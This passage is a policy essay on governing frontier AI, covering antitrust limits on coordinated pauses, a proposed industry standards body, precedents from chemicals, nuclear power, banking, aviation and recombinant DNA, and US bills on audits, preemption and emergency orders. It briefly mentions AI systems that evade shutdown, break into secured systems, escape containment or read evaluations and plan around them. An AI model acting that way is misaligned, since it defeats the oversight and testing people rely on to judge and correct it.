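Felstead argues that the legal risk depends on how companies design a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should stop work on similar models. If each company decides alone whether to stop, there is no agreement to challenge. A formal pact among rivals carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses, are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. The features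 that make a pause credible, such as verification and consequences for leaving, also help prove that the companies made an agreement.

SAFA could probably do some of its planned work with little legal risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares sharing vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques to sharing information about cyber threats, which federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Agreements on release dates or the pace of development are much riskier. A common danger threshold falls between the two, because a score that blocks a release is both a technical standard and a limit on output.

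Federal officials have been skeptical of any antitrust exemption. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, but Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver for the three companies to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Lehane was discussing talks, not a joint slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a joint slowdown.

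A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier developer that has a concern. But a favorable letter wouldn't bind state attorneys general, or private plaintiffs, who can claim triple damages.

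Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, though unlikely soon. If the law required every developer to stop at a certain threshold, a company that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. Supervision can also protect agreements that do the public no good. The New York Stock Exchange fixed its members' commissions until 1975, and the Supreme Court held that year that the SEC's oversight shielded the practice from antitrust law. A government supervising an AI industry body would need to watch for rules that protect members' profits as well as rules that are too weak.

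### Smaller and open-weight developers

If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks objected to Amodei's proposals on these grounds, arguing that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Thomas replies that compliance costs hardly matter to a company spending billions on a frontier model. This is a good answer as long as the rules cover only such companies, but Ball warns that a fixed threshold gradually applies to smaller firms as the frontier advances.

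Control over the standards may matter more than their cost. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere's safety framework scored lowest of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues assessed, so Gomez has his own reasons to resist. But he is right that companies that choose the tests have an advantage. They know those tests best, and may choose ones that suit their models without intending to exclude anybody.

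Open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for anyone to download, often can't monitor how people use their models and can't stop users from removing the safeguards, as Ball notes. A standard that required usage monitoring could therefore exclude them even if their models were harmless. Suspension, Thomas's main penalty, would not work well on them either, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A supervised body would have to test such a model before release and assume that users will remove its safeguards. Some capable models would rightly fail that test.

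Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to be in SAFA's first round of evaluations, according to 李, but its standards could cover them later if their models become capable enough. They avoid some early costs but may have little say in rules that later apply to them.

### Whether the supervisor can come later

American finance shows that a government can bring an established industry body under supervision. Brokers founded what became the New York Stock Exchange in 1792, but Congress placed it under the SEC only in 1934, after the crash of 1929, and did not require exchanges to get the SEC's approval for rule changes until 1975. For FINRA's predecessor, the law came first. Congress provided for such associations in 1938, and this one registered the next year. It still failed to stop misconduct by Nasdaq dealers, so supervision from the start does not guarantee that an industry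 body will avoid capture.

If SAFA were set up early, a later agency could take over its staff, tests and reporting rules instead of starting from nothing, much as Thomas hopes to build on the Frontier Model Forum. While Congress was still debating, the companies would also learn which standards are workable.

The danger is that legislators will treat SAFA as a reason to delay legislation. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating new bodies that may not solve the problem. Senator Bernie Sanders has said that the world needs binding international rules, "not voluntary standards from the industry". Companies outside SAFA might also fight harder against a law that gave legal force to standards their rivals had written. Zuckerberg and Huang opposed the public-private regulator before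 any such standards existed.

The founders could make a later move to federal supervision easier by giving outsiders a majority on SAFA's board, publishing its tests, and stating in its charter that it will accept a federal supervisor. They would give up little by doing so if they want federal oversight. If SAFA instead kept its tests secret and gave its founders permanent control, a new agency would have to either approve rules it couldn't judge or start again.

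Congress could also avoid naming SAFA in a statute. The 1938 law set conditions and let associations apply for registration. Under a similar law for AI, SAFA would have to meet Congress's conditions before it gained any legal power. If SAFA refused, another body could apply.

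## What other industries show about the order

The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no government supervisor and, as far as has been reported, no penalties. The American chemical industry adopted much the same arrangement in the late 1980s, and researchers have measured how well it worked. Nuclear power, banking, aviation, genetic engineering and British finance each combined law and self-governance in a different order. Nobody has measured their results nearly as well, so the evidence for them comes mostly from histories and official inquiries.

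### Chemicals: codes without penalties

A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt.

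The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress once a year, so in principle it could satisfy the waste code by using less office paper. The association could expel a member for persistent breaches but had never done so by 2000, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". These codes are about the closest parallel in another industry to voluntary AI safety frameworks.

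King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the federal Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories have had to report their emissions since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and sector:

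relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. This second result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, which meant estimating the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period. So the study is fairly good evidence that membership didn't speed up improvement, but weak evidence that it slowed it down.

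The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same years. Anyone who looked only at members would probably have called the programme a success. That mistake will be hard to avoid with AI commitments, because almost every leading American developer has made similar promises and there are few that haven't to compare them with.

Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of its methods suggests that membership cut accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants, while another suggests a cut less than a quarter as large. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. The voluntary code may have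 worked better for accidents because an explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. If so, self-governance by AI developers should be most reliable for risks that would hurt the developers directly.

The association eventually added outside checks. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that when a campaign group telephoned 192 of its members' plants in 1992 with nine questions about their policies, only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. Reviews by other companies began in 1996 but apparently made little difference. When Lenox presented further findings in 2002, the industry could reply that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member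 needed certification from an independent third party.

Certification seems to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. The published version of the accident research, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed a small benefit. Li and colleagues suggest that companies already had their own reasons to prevent accidents, and that American regulation had caught up with the codes by 2002.

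Another possible reason is that the certifiers examined companies' management practices, not their emissions. A company with good procedures could pass even if its targets were modest. The audits that Illinois will require of AI developers have a similar weakness.

King later argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes need both impartial checks and some outside force to discipline members, such as campaigners or a threat of government regulation. Responsible Care started with very little of either. But chemical companies had to report their emissions, in pounds, to a public database. AI risk has no such measure, so a weak AI code would be much harder to expose.

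### Nuclear power: rules first, then self-governance

American nuclear plants were subject to binding federal rules long before the industry had its own inspectorate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulating them from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. Four years later, a fairly minor mechanical failure and a series of operator errors destroyed a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

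According to a history published by the NRC, regulators had been worrying about the wrong accident. They had assumed that a serious loss of coolant would most likely come from a break in a large pipe. Malfunctions like those in the actual accident had already happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. Officials had written detailed rules for the danger they expected, and they hadn't learned from the near misses. Both failures could easily recur in AI.

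The NRC responded with more rules. It tightened the training and licensing of operators, required evacuation plans for everyone within ten miles of a plant, and decided to station at least two inspectors at each site. The hours it spent checking plants had doubled by the early 1980s.

The operators also founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. Its teams of about 20 people, many of them borrowed from other utilities, spend two weeks at each site every other year. Senior executives from the utilities sit on its board, and the industry's insurer charges more to cover a plant that INPO rates poorly.

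Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, gives INPO much of the credit for a transformation in nuclear safety. As the title suggests, every operator had a reason to care about the worst-run plant, because another meltdown anywhere might have ended the whole industry. King and Lenox list three more reasons Rees gives for INPO's success: there were few companies, government regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC inspected the plant itself and ordered it to shut down.

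The results look good but are hard to interpret. According to slides by Ellis, a former head of INPO, the typical American reactor could run at about 91% of full capacity between 2007 and 2014. That figure measures reliability, which is only loosely related to safety. No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979, but the NRC tightened its rules and inspections when INPO began work, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Ellis himself calls self-regulation "not sufficient".

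The regulator's threat wasn't always credible either. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) argued that the industry had captured the NRC and that major safety problems had gone unresolved for years. In autumn 2001, NRC inspectors worried about corrosion at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant and prepared an emergency order to close it. Senior officials held back, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. Workers later found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel.

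The shift to looser rules, which Schuett and colleagues cite as a precedent for AI, came more than a decade after the Three Mile Island accident. In 1991 the commissioners asked their staff to study rules that specified a result and left the method to the operator. In 1994 consultants complained in a report for the industry that existing rules were pricing nuclear power out of the market. But the commission also had better evidence by then. In the 1980s, its estimates of the chance of a core melting could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Research after the accident improved the methods, and in 1995 the commissioners endorsed using them widely.

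Even then they were cautious. In 1997 they required a new reactor design to include a spray system that, based on the risk estimates, it probably didn't need. Inspectors also struggled with the change. The staff had announced a move to performance-based inspections in 1987, but eight years later the agency's inspector general found that plant inspectors still didn't clearly understand how to do them. An AI regulator that loosened its rules would need to retrain its staff too, and might find it harder to judge results than to check whether developers followed prescribed steps.

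Strict regulation probably raised the cost of nuclear power by a lot. The Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts took four years to get from a construction permit application to an operating licence, from 1956 to 1960. Seabrook in New Hampshire took 17 years, from 1973 to 1990, and cost about 23 times as much per unit of capacity, before adjusting for inflation. Inflation, protests and state politics explain some of that gap. But the industry ordered no new plants for decades after 1978, and people who fear overregulating AI can reasonably point to this.

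The NRC and INPO still work side by side and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The biggest problem with copying this arrangement is that frontier developers can lose customers to one another. Most utilities of the 1980s had a local monopoly, so an operator lost no customers by helping a neighbour or closing a plant for repairs.

### Banking: private supervision and an unused power

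Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the New York clearing house as evidence that a contract between companies can come before law. Banks founded it in 1853 to settle payments with one another. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house examined it, published the findings, and could suspend or expel a bank that failed the examination. The members had their own money at stake, because in a panic they issued joint certificates and shared the losses if a borrower defaulted.

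The order was less clear-cut than that account suggests. New York State had set up a banking department in 1851, and federal officials began examining nationally chartered banks in the 1860s. The banks' private arrangements added a way to decide quickly, in an emergency, which members were sound enough to support.

The clearing house's weak point was the companies outside it. In 1903 it told trust companies, which competed with banks, that they would have to hold larger cash reserves to keep using its services. Most of them left. When panic broke out in 1907, it hit the trust companies hardest, and Congress created the Federal Reserve six years later. An AI standards body that raised its requirements could lose members in the same way, unless leaving hurt them more than staying.

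Nobody has a good measure of how many failures the clearing house prevented. Panics kept happening, but they might have been worse without it. The clearing house also had an advantage that an AI body would lack, because a banker could judge reasonably well from a rival's loans and cash whether it could pay its debts.

By 2023, bank supervisors had far more legal power, but Credit Suisse still collapsed. Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, had criticised the bank for years. FINMA reported in its account of the crisis that it carried out 108 on-site reviews between 2018 and 2022 and found 382 problems that needed action. It used many of its powers but, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, never the strongest. In March 2023 the bank lost its customers' confidence, and the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS over a weekend.

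FINMA could order changes, restrict the bank's business or ultimately withdraw its licence, but it couldn't fine the bank, a power it later asked for. It therefore had no sanction between restricting the bank's business and withdrawing its licence, which officials are reluctant to do to a bank of that size. A government might be similarly reluctant to shut down an AI developer that hospitals, banks and government departments relied on.

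If FINMA had used its strongest power earlier, the collapse might simply have come sooner. But the case shows that a supervisor with excellent access can find hundreds of problems and still be unable to get them fixed. The same could happen to embedded evaluators, who have less power than FINMA did.

### Aviation: delegation after decades of rules

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before the plane can carry passengers. It has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf, because they know the designs and the agency can't hire enough engineers. While this arrangement was in place, major airline accidents fell from about 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by the early 1990s, even though flights had grown at least tenfold. Better engines, navigation and training caused much of the decline, so it doesn't prove that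 delegation was safe.

Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX as the most recent example of how letting a company check itself can fail. The plane had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

A panel of aviation regulators from several countries reported on the certification in October 2019. It found that different groups at the FAA had received information about the software in fragments. Boeing had also made the software more powerful during development, and the agency's staff didn't fully understand the effect of the change. About 45 people at the FAA oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees who did delegated work.

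A congressional investigation the next year found that Boeing had withheld important information, and that some of the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had known about problems and not reported them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of such employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that let the FAA approve the people manufacturers chose for this work and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

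Amodei's proposal to regulate AI somewhat like aircraft would therefore need more than a licence requirement. The FAA had detailed rules, legal power to refuse certification and decades of experience, and still lost track of a critical system. An AI agency would start with fewer experts and depend even more on what developers told it. Late changes like Boeing's would be a particular problem because they are routine in AI.

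Aviation is also easier to regulate in some ways. A crash is obvious, investigators can usually recover the flight recorders, and an agency can ground every plane of the same type within days. A harmful model might go unnoticed for months, and no agency could withdraw an open-weight model after its release.

### Recombinant DNA: scientists stop first

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's. Some worried that bacteria altered this way might spread disease. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until they understood the risks better, and as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

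About 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The scientists agreed to restart most recombinant DNA research, with precautions matched to the risk. Low-risk experiments needed ordinary laboratory care, riskier ones needed sealed facilities or weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab, and scientists were not to attempt the most dangerous ones.

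The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after the letter. The guidelines weren't a general law, but an institution that broke them could lose its grants. The NIH cut some of Martin Cline's federal funding after Cline, of the University of California, attempted gene therapy on patients in 1980 without the required approvals.

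The guidelines did not apply to companies that took no federal money, though many followed them voluntarily. Congress considered several bills to cover everyone but passed none. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines binding on all laboratories there.

The NIH began relaxing its guidelines on recombinant DNA research in 1978, as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. Researchers know of no serious outbreak caused by this work. The precautions may have helped, but if the danger was small to begin with, the record would look the same without them.

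Asilomar is the most encouraging precedent for people who want AI developers to stop voluntarily and let government follow, but it was unusually easy. The scientists mostly worked at universities on public grants, so one agency, the NIH, could threaten the funding of nearly all of them at once. They gave up a few months of work on some experiments. Frontier developers have private money and would give up revenue. An American government that tried to copy the NIH would need another way to apply pressure, perhaps through federal contracts or access to computing, and even that would affect developers very unevenly.

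Scientists could also adopt the precautions quickly because they already knew how to contain microbes. AI researchers don't agree on what would contain a model that tried to escape.

### British finance: principles without enough supervision

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) gained its full powers in 2001. It had a long rulebook but put great weight on 11 broad principles, such as the duty to do business with skill and care, and from the mid-2000s it tried to rely on them more. It wanted to hold managers responsible for results and let them choose how to achieve them.

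Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied heavily on short-term borrowing, suffered a run in September 2007. In 2008, the FSA's internal auditors reported that its supervision of the bank had involved too little contact, too few staff and weak oversight by managers. The agency had allowed three years between full assessments of the bank, although it was growing very fast.

Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in 2008, went further in his official review the next year. He blamed the belief that markets would correct themselves and that senior managers could be trusted to control their own risks. Supervisors had checked whether a bank had the right systems and procedures but paid too little attention to whether its business was sound. The FSA's later report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland reached a similar conclusion. Hector Sants, the agency's chief executive, said in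 2009 that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Parliament broke up the FSA, and two new regulators took over in 2013.

This is the most worrying case for the plan Schuett and colleagues recommend, which also starts with principles. They insist on close oversight, which the FSA mostly failed to provide. But the FSA had more than 2,000 staff and could look at banks' accounts, and it still let companies decide in practice what the principles required. Today's AI agencies are much smaller. A government that adopted the principles but postponed the supervision would repeat the FSA's mistake.

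The principles may not deserve most of the blame. The main capital rules for banks were detailed and international, and they let banks hold far too little capital. American finance relied more on specific rules and had a crisis just as bad. Britain's new regulators also kept broad principles, which suggests that officials thought intrusive supervision mattered more than replacing them.

### What the cases have in common

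| Case | Who moved first | Public sanction behind self-governance | Could the regulator judge the work? | What triggered change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemicals | Industry, on top of existing law | None for breaking the codes | It could see emissions, but had no role in the codes | Bhopal, then criticism of self-assessment |
| Nuclear power | Government | NRC could close a plant | Mostly, but it missed important warnings | Three Mile Island, then costs and better risk estimates |
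| New York banks | State officials, then banks | Limited; banks mainly disciplined one another | In part | The 1907 panic |
| Credit Suisse | Government | Licence withdrawal, but no fines | Yes, it found many problems | The bank's collapse |
| Boeing | Government | FAA could refuse approval or ground planes | Not for the critical software | Two crashes |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists | Loss of federal grants | Yes, with scientists' advice | Scientists' worries, then reassuring evidence |
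| British finance | Government | Fines and loss of permission to trade | Often not, with too little scrutiny of business models | Northern Rock and the 2008 crisis |

Self-governance seems to work better when somebody outside the industry can impose a serious loss. The NRC backed INPO and the NIH backed the DNA scientists, while Responsible Care had no comparable backing and did little to reduce pollution. King and Lenox drew roughly this conclusion from comparing Responsible Care with INPO, so those two programmes can't also serve as an independent test of it.

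Sanctions aren't enough if officials don't understand what they are supervising or won't act on what they know. FAA officials lacked the understanding, FINMA officials didn't act on what they knew, and the FSA had some of both problems. All three agencies had stronger legal powers than any American AI agency has now. A law that lets officials block a model would therefore not by itself ensure effective supervision.

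In nuclear power and DNA research, officials began with fairly strict requirements and relaxed them as they learned more, which is some comfort to people who worry that early AI rules would be permanent. But the NIH started relaxing its guidelines within about two years, while the NRC took far longer, and by then the industry had stopped ordering plants. The NIH could revise its guidelines without asking Congress, and the new evidence about the risks was reassuring. AI rules might be as easy to revise if an agency wrote them, but the evidence about AI may not be reassuring.

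Most of the changes came after a disaster or a financial crisis. The DNA scientists are the exception, and they acted on a danger that turned out to be small. None of these industries offers an example of people correctly foreseeing a catastrophe, agreeing to stop and then getting a law passed in time. That may be partly because successful prevention leaves little to investigate, so historians and governments write far more about failures.

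This bias in the record is one reason not to treat the cases as proof. The cases were also chosen because they followed different orders, and a different selection might point the other way. They differ in too many respects to isolate the effect of order. Even if each of the table's four comparisons had only two possible answers, there would be 16 combinations, and seven rows can cover fewer than half of them. Only the chemical studies have a comparison group to show what would have happened under another order.

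Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the older safeguards dealt with slower technologies, mostly inside one country, and with risks that people could describe in advance and usually reverse. An AI model may also be able to read the test and plan around it. A reactor or aircraft cannot do this, and a bank could do it only if its managers agreed.

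## How a staged system moves from one stage to the next

In most of those industries, the government changed how it regulated only after a disaster or a financial crisis. A legislature can try to avoid waiting for one by writing the next stage into the law in advance.

### Ways to write the next stage into a law

The simplest way to move to the next stage is to set a date. Illinois's audits begin in January 2028, which gives developers and auditors time to prepare. But a duty with a fixed date takes effect even if no one has worked out how to do the audits. A law can instead start the duty after some event, such as the government licensing the first auditor. Companies then don't face a duty they can't meet, but the duty won't start if officials never issue a licence.

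A capability trigger starts a duty when models can do something dangerous. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is an example. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it defines superintelligence partly by whether a system can speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. A capability trigger depends on measuring the capability, but Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

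A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This limits the damage a bad law can do, but it also lets opponents end a good law just by blocking its renewal. A review duty is milder because it only requires an agency to re-examine a rule at intervals, and the agency can leave the rule unchanged.

Any rule that sets a deadline for the government needs to state what happens if officials miss it. A June 2026 House draft does this well for whistleblowers. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Labor Department and, if it hasn't decided within 180 days, sue in federal court.

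Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, also moves a system from one stage to the next. The date it takes effect can matter as much as whether Congress should preempt state law at all, which is what people usually argue about.

### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft on 4 June 2026, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covers much more than frontier safety, including workforce training and fraud.

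Its safety rules resemble the state laws. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would have a year to publish a safety framework and start complying with it. It would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, but each day would count as a separate violation.

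The draft goes beyond the states on audits. Large developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which would check every six months whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Illinois's auditors will check only compliance. To get a licence under the draft, a verification organisation would have to show that it was independent of the industry and submit its testing methods for approval.

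The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the federal testing body was then called, would issue the licences. The draft authorises $100 million a year for the centre through fiscal 2029, ten times its recent appropriation, and lets it charge fees. Congress would still have to provide the money in a later spending bill, and could provide much less.

The draft sets no deadline for the licensing rules, yet it requires developers to hire a licensed auditor within a year. If the centre took two years to write the rules, no developer could meet that requirement on time.

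State laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" would lose their force on the day the act passed. Three years later, the preemption would end, along with the framework and audit duties and the centre's legal basis. A state law displaced by a federal one normally stays on the books, so California could presumably enforce SB 53 again if Congress did nothing. Ending the preemption and the safety duties together is fairly sensible, because developers that wanted to keep the preemption would have a reason to support renewing the duties too. If only the duties expired, the same developers would gain by blocking renewal.

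### What the July bill changed

Obernolte and Trahan then split the package and introduced the frontier safety part on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who needs a safety framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million last year | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years |
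| Minimum content of frameworks | Commerce Department may set it | Commerce Department must set it within 180 days |
| Compliance audits | Licensed auditor, every six months | Independent auditor without a licence, every year |
| Checks on whether the framework is adequate | Same licensed auditor | Licensed auditor, at least every six months, only for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
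| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same, but $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None | Commerce Secretary |
| Agency funding | $100 million a year authorised, plus fees | Fees that cover only the cost of registering developers |
| State laws displaced | Those on model development | Those on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
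| Expiry | Three years | None |

The spending test partly fixes the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about companies that spend heavily before they have much to sell. A developer with $60 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending would need a framework under the July bill but not the June draft. A developer with no revenue would still not need one.

Requiring minimum standards for frameworks is the biggest improvement over the state laws, which let a developer comply by setting itself easy standards. The daily penalties are also much stronger than California's. A developer that went without a required framework for 100 days could owe $100 million. At a 20% chance of detection, that would deter breaches worth less than $20 million to the developer, compared with $200,000 in California. The penalty for a one-day breach would still be at most $1 million.

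Mitigation counts as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a weaker standard than "adequate" suggests. A model that produces $50 billion of benefits a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass on a simple comparison, because its expected damage is $10 billion a year. Many people would not accept that risk in return for those benefits.

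A licensed auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The auditor couldn't block the model, but the Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. The bill would make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would therefore outlaw an improvised blockade like that of June 2026 if officials justified it on those grounds.

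The emergency procedure has strict defaults that favour the developer. The Secretary can quickly issue a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, and the Secretary has five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. After that, the Secretary can't issue another provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding. These limits protect companies from being banned indefinitely on weak evidence, but they require a small agency to assess a dangerous model in about six weeks.

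The bill requires a review of the coverage thresholds every two years, but officials could only raise them. As training methods improve, dangerous models could be trained with less computing than the threshold, and the Commerce Department would have no power to lower it.

### The gap between state and federal law

In a June analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan examined OpenAI's proposed federal framework and warned that if preemption comes first, working state laws will disappear before the federal system can replace them. Congress can displace state laws in one sentence, but test methods, definitions and qualified auditors may take years to put in place. She cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

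Suppose state laws end at month 0, federal audits start at month 24, and everything expires at month 36. Audits would not be mandatory for the first two years. If Congress needed a year to debate renewal, it would have to start at month 24, before it had seen a full set of audit reports.

The expiry date could also discourage firms from becoming auditors. A firm that spent $10 million on staff and secure facilities, and then earned $5 million a year, would need two years to break even but would have only one guaranteed year of business.

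Congress could avoid most of this by letting preemption begin only when the audits do.

| | Months 0–24 | Months 24–36 | After month 36, if Congress does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preemption at once | No state rules, no federal audits | Federal audits | State laws apply again |
| Preemption once audits operate | State laws | Federal audits | State laws apply again |

Starting preemption later also improves companies' incentives. If state laws end at once, a company that dislikes audits gains from every delay in licensing auditors. Keeping those laws until the audits work gives companies that want a single national standard a reason to press for the agency's funding. Officials might license a weak auditor just to trigger preemption, but Congress could guard against that by also requiring a completed assessment of at least one developer.

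The FRONTIER Act also leaves a gap, though a smaller one than in the example. If it became law on 1 July 2027, California's and New York's framework rules would stop applying that day, but the federal ones would not bind developers until July 2028. For that year, a developer could weaken its framework without having to publish a justification. The federal system for receiving incident reports wouldn't be due until the end of December 2027. Illinois's audits would never begin, and federal compliance audits would start about six months later than Illinois's would have.

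The adequacy assessments would take longest. Developers would have a year to hire a licensed auditor, starting when the Commerce Department licensed the first one able to take on a client. If the department wrote its rules in six months and issued that licence six months later, the assessments would be due in July 2029, at month 24. That date is probably optimistic, because the bill sets no deadline for the first licence and provides no money for licensing.

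In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the nonprofit AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements were ready. Supporters of immediate preemption could reply that states would use the extra time to pass more laws. Congress could prevent this by blocking new state laws immediately and keeping existing ones in force until the federal duties begin.

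The July text might allow something like this by accident. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations, and a state could argue that SB 53's are not new. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so a court might well disagree.

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would change the bill's preemption of state laws to a federal floor. State laws that protect people more than the bill does would survive, and weaker ones would be preempted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The federal 72-hour reporting deadline would presumably replace California's 15-day one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure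 and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

A federal floor might not close the gap. Illinois's audits check less than the federal assessments would, so they could count as weaker and be preempted before any federal assessment takes place. That would depend on whether courts compare state law with the federal duties already in force or with everything the act will eventually require. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

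### When the government is late

The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review models, and would let a developer release its model if the government missed its deadline. OpenAI's blueprint has a similar default. Khan objects that the review in OpenAI's version restrains developers only if the reviewing agency has enough staff to finish on time, and the same objection applies to the Act.

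Suppose an agency can complete two reviews a month, five developers submit models at once, and the law lets a model go on sale after 30 days even if its review is unfinished. Three models would go on sale without a completed review. If the law instead held every model until its review was finished, the last developer would wait two and a half months, even if its model was harmless. Understaffing would therefore expose the public to unreviewed models under the first rule and delay developers under the second. Developers have lobbyists, so the second rule seems more likely to get the agency funded.

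If a review runs past its deadline, a law could also let the developer release the model only to a limited group of customers until the review ends. The law should pause the deadline while the developer owes the agency information, since otherwise a company could win approval by answering slowly.

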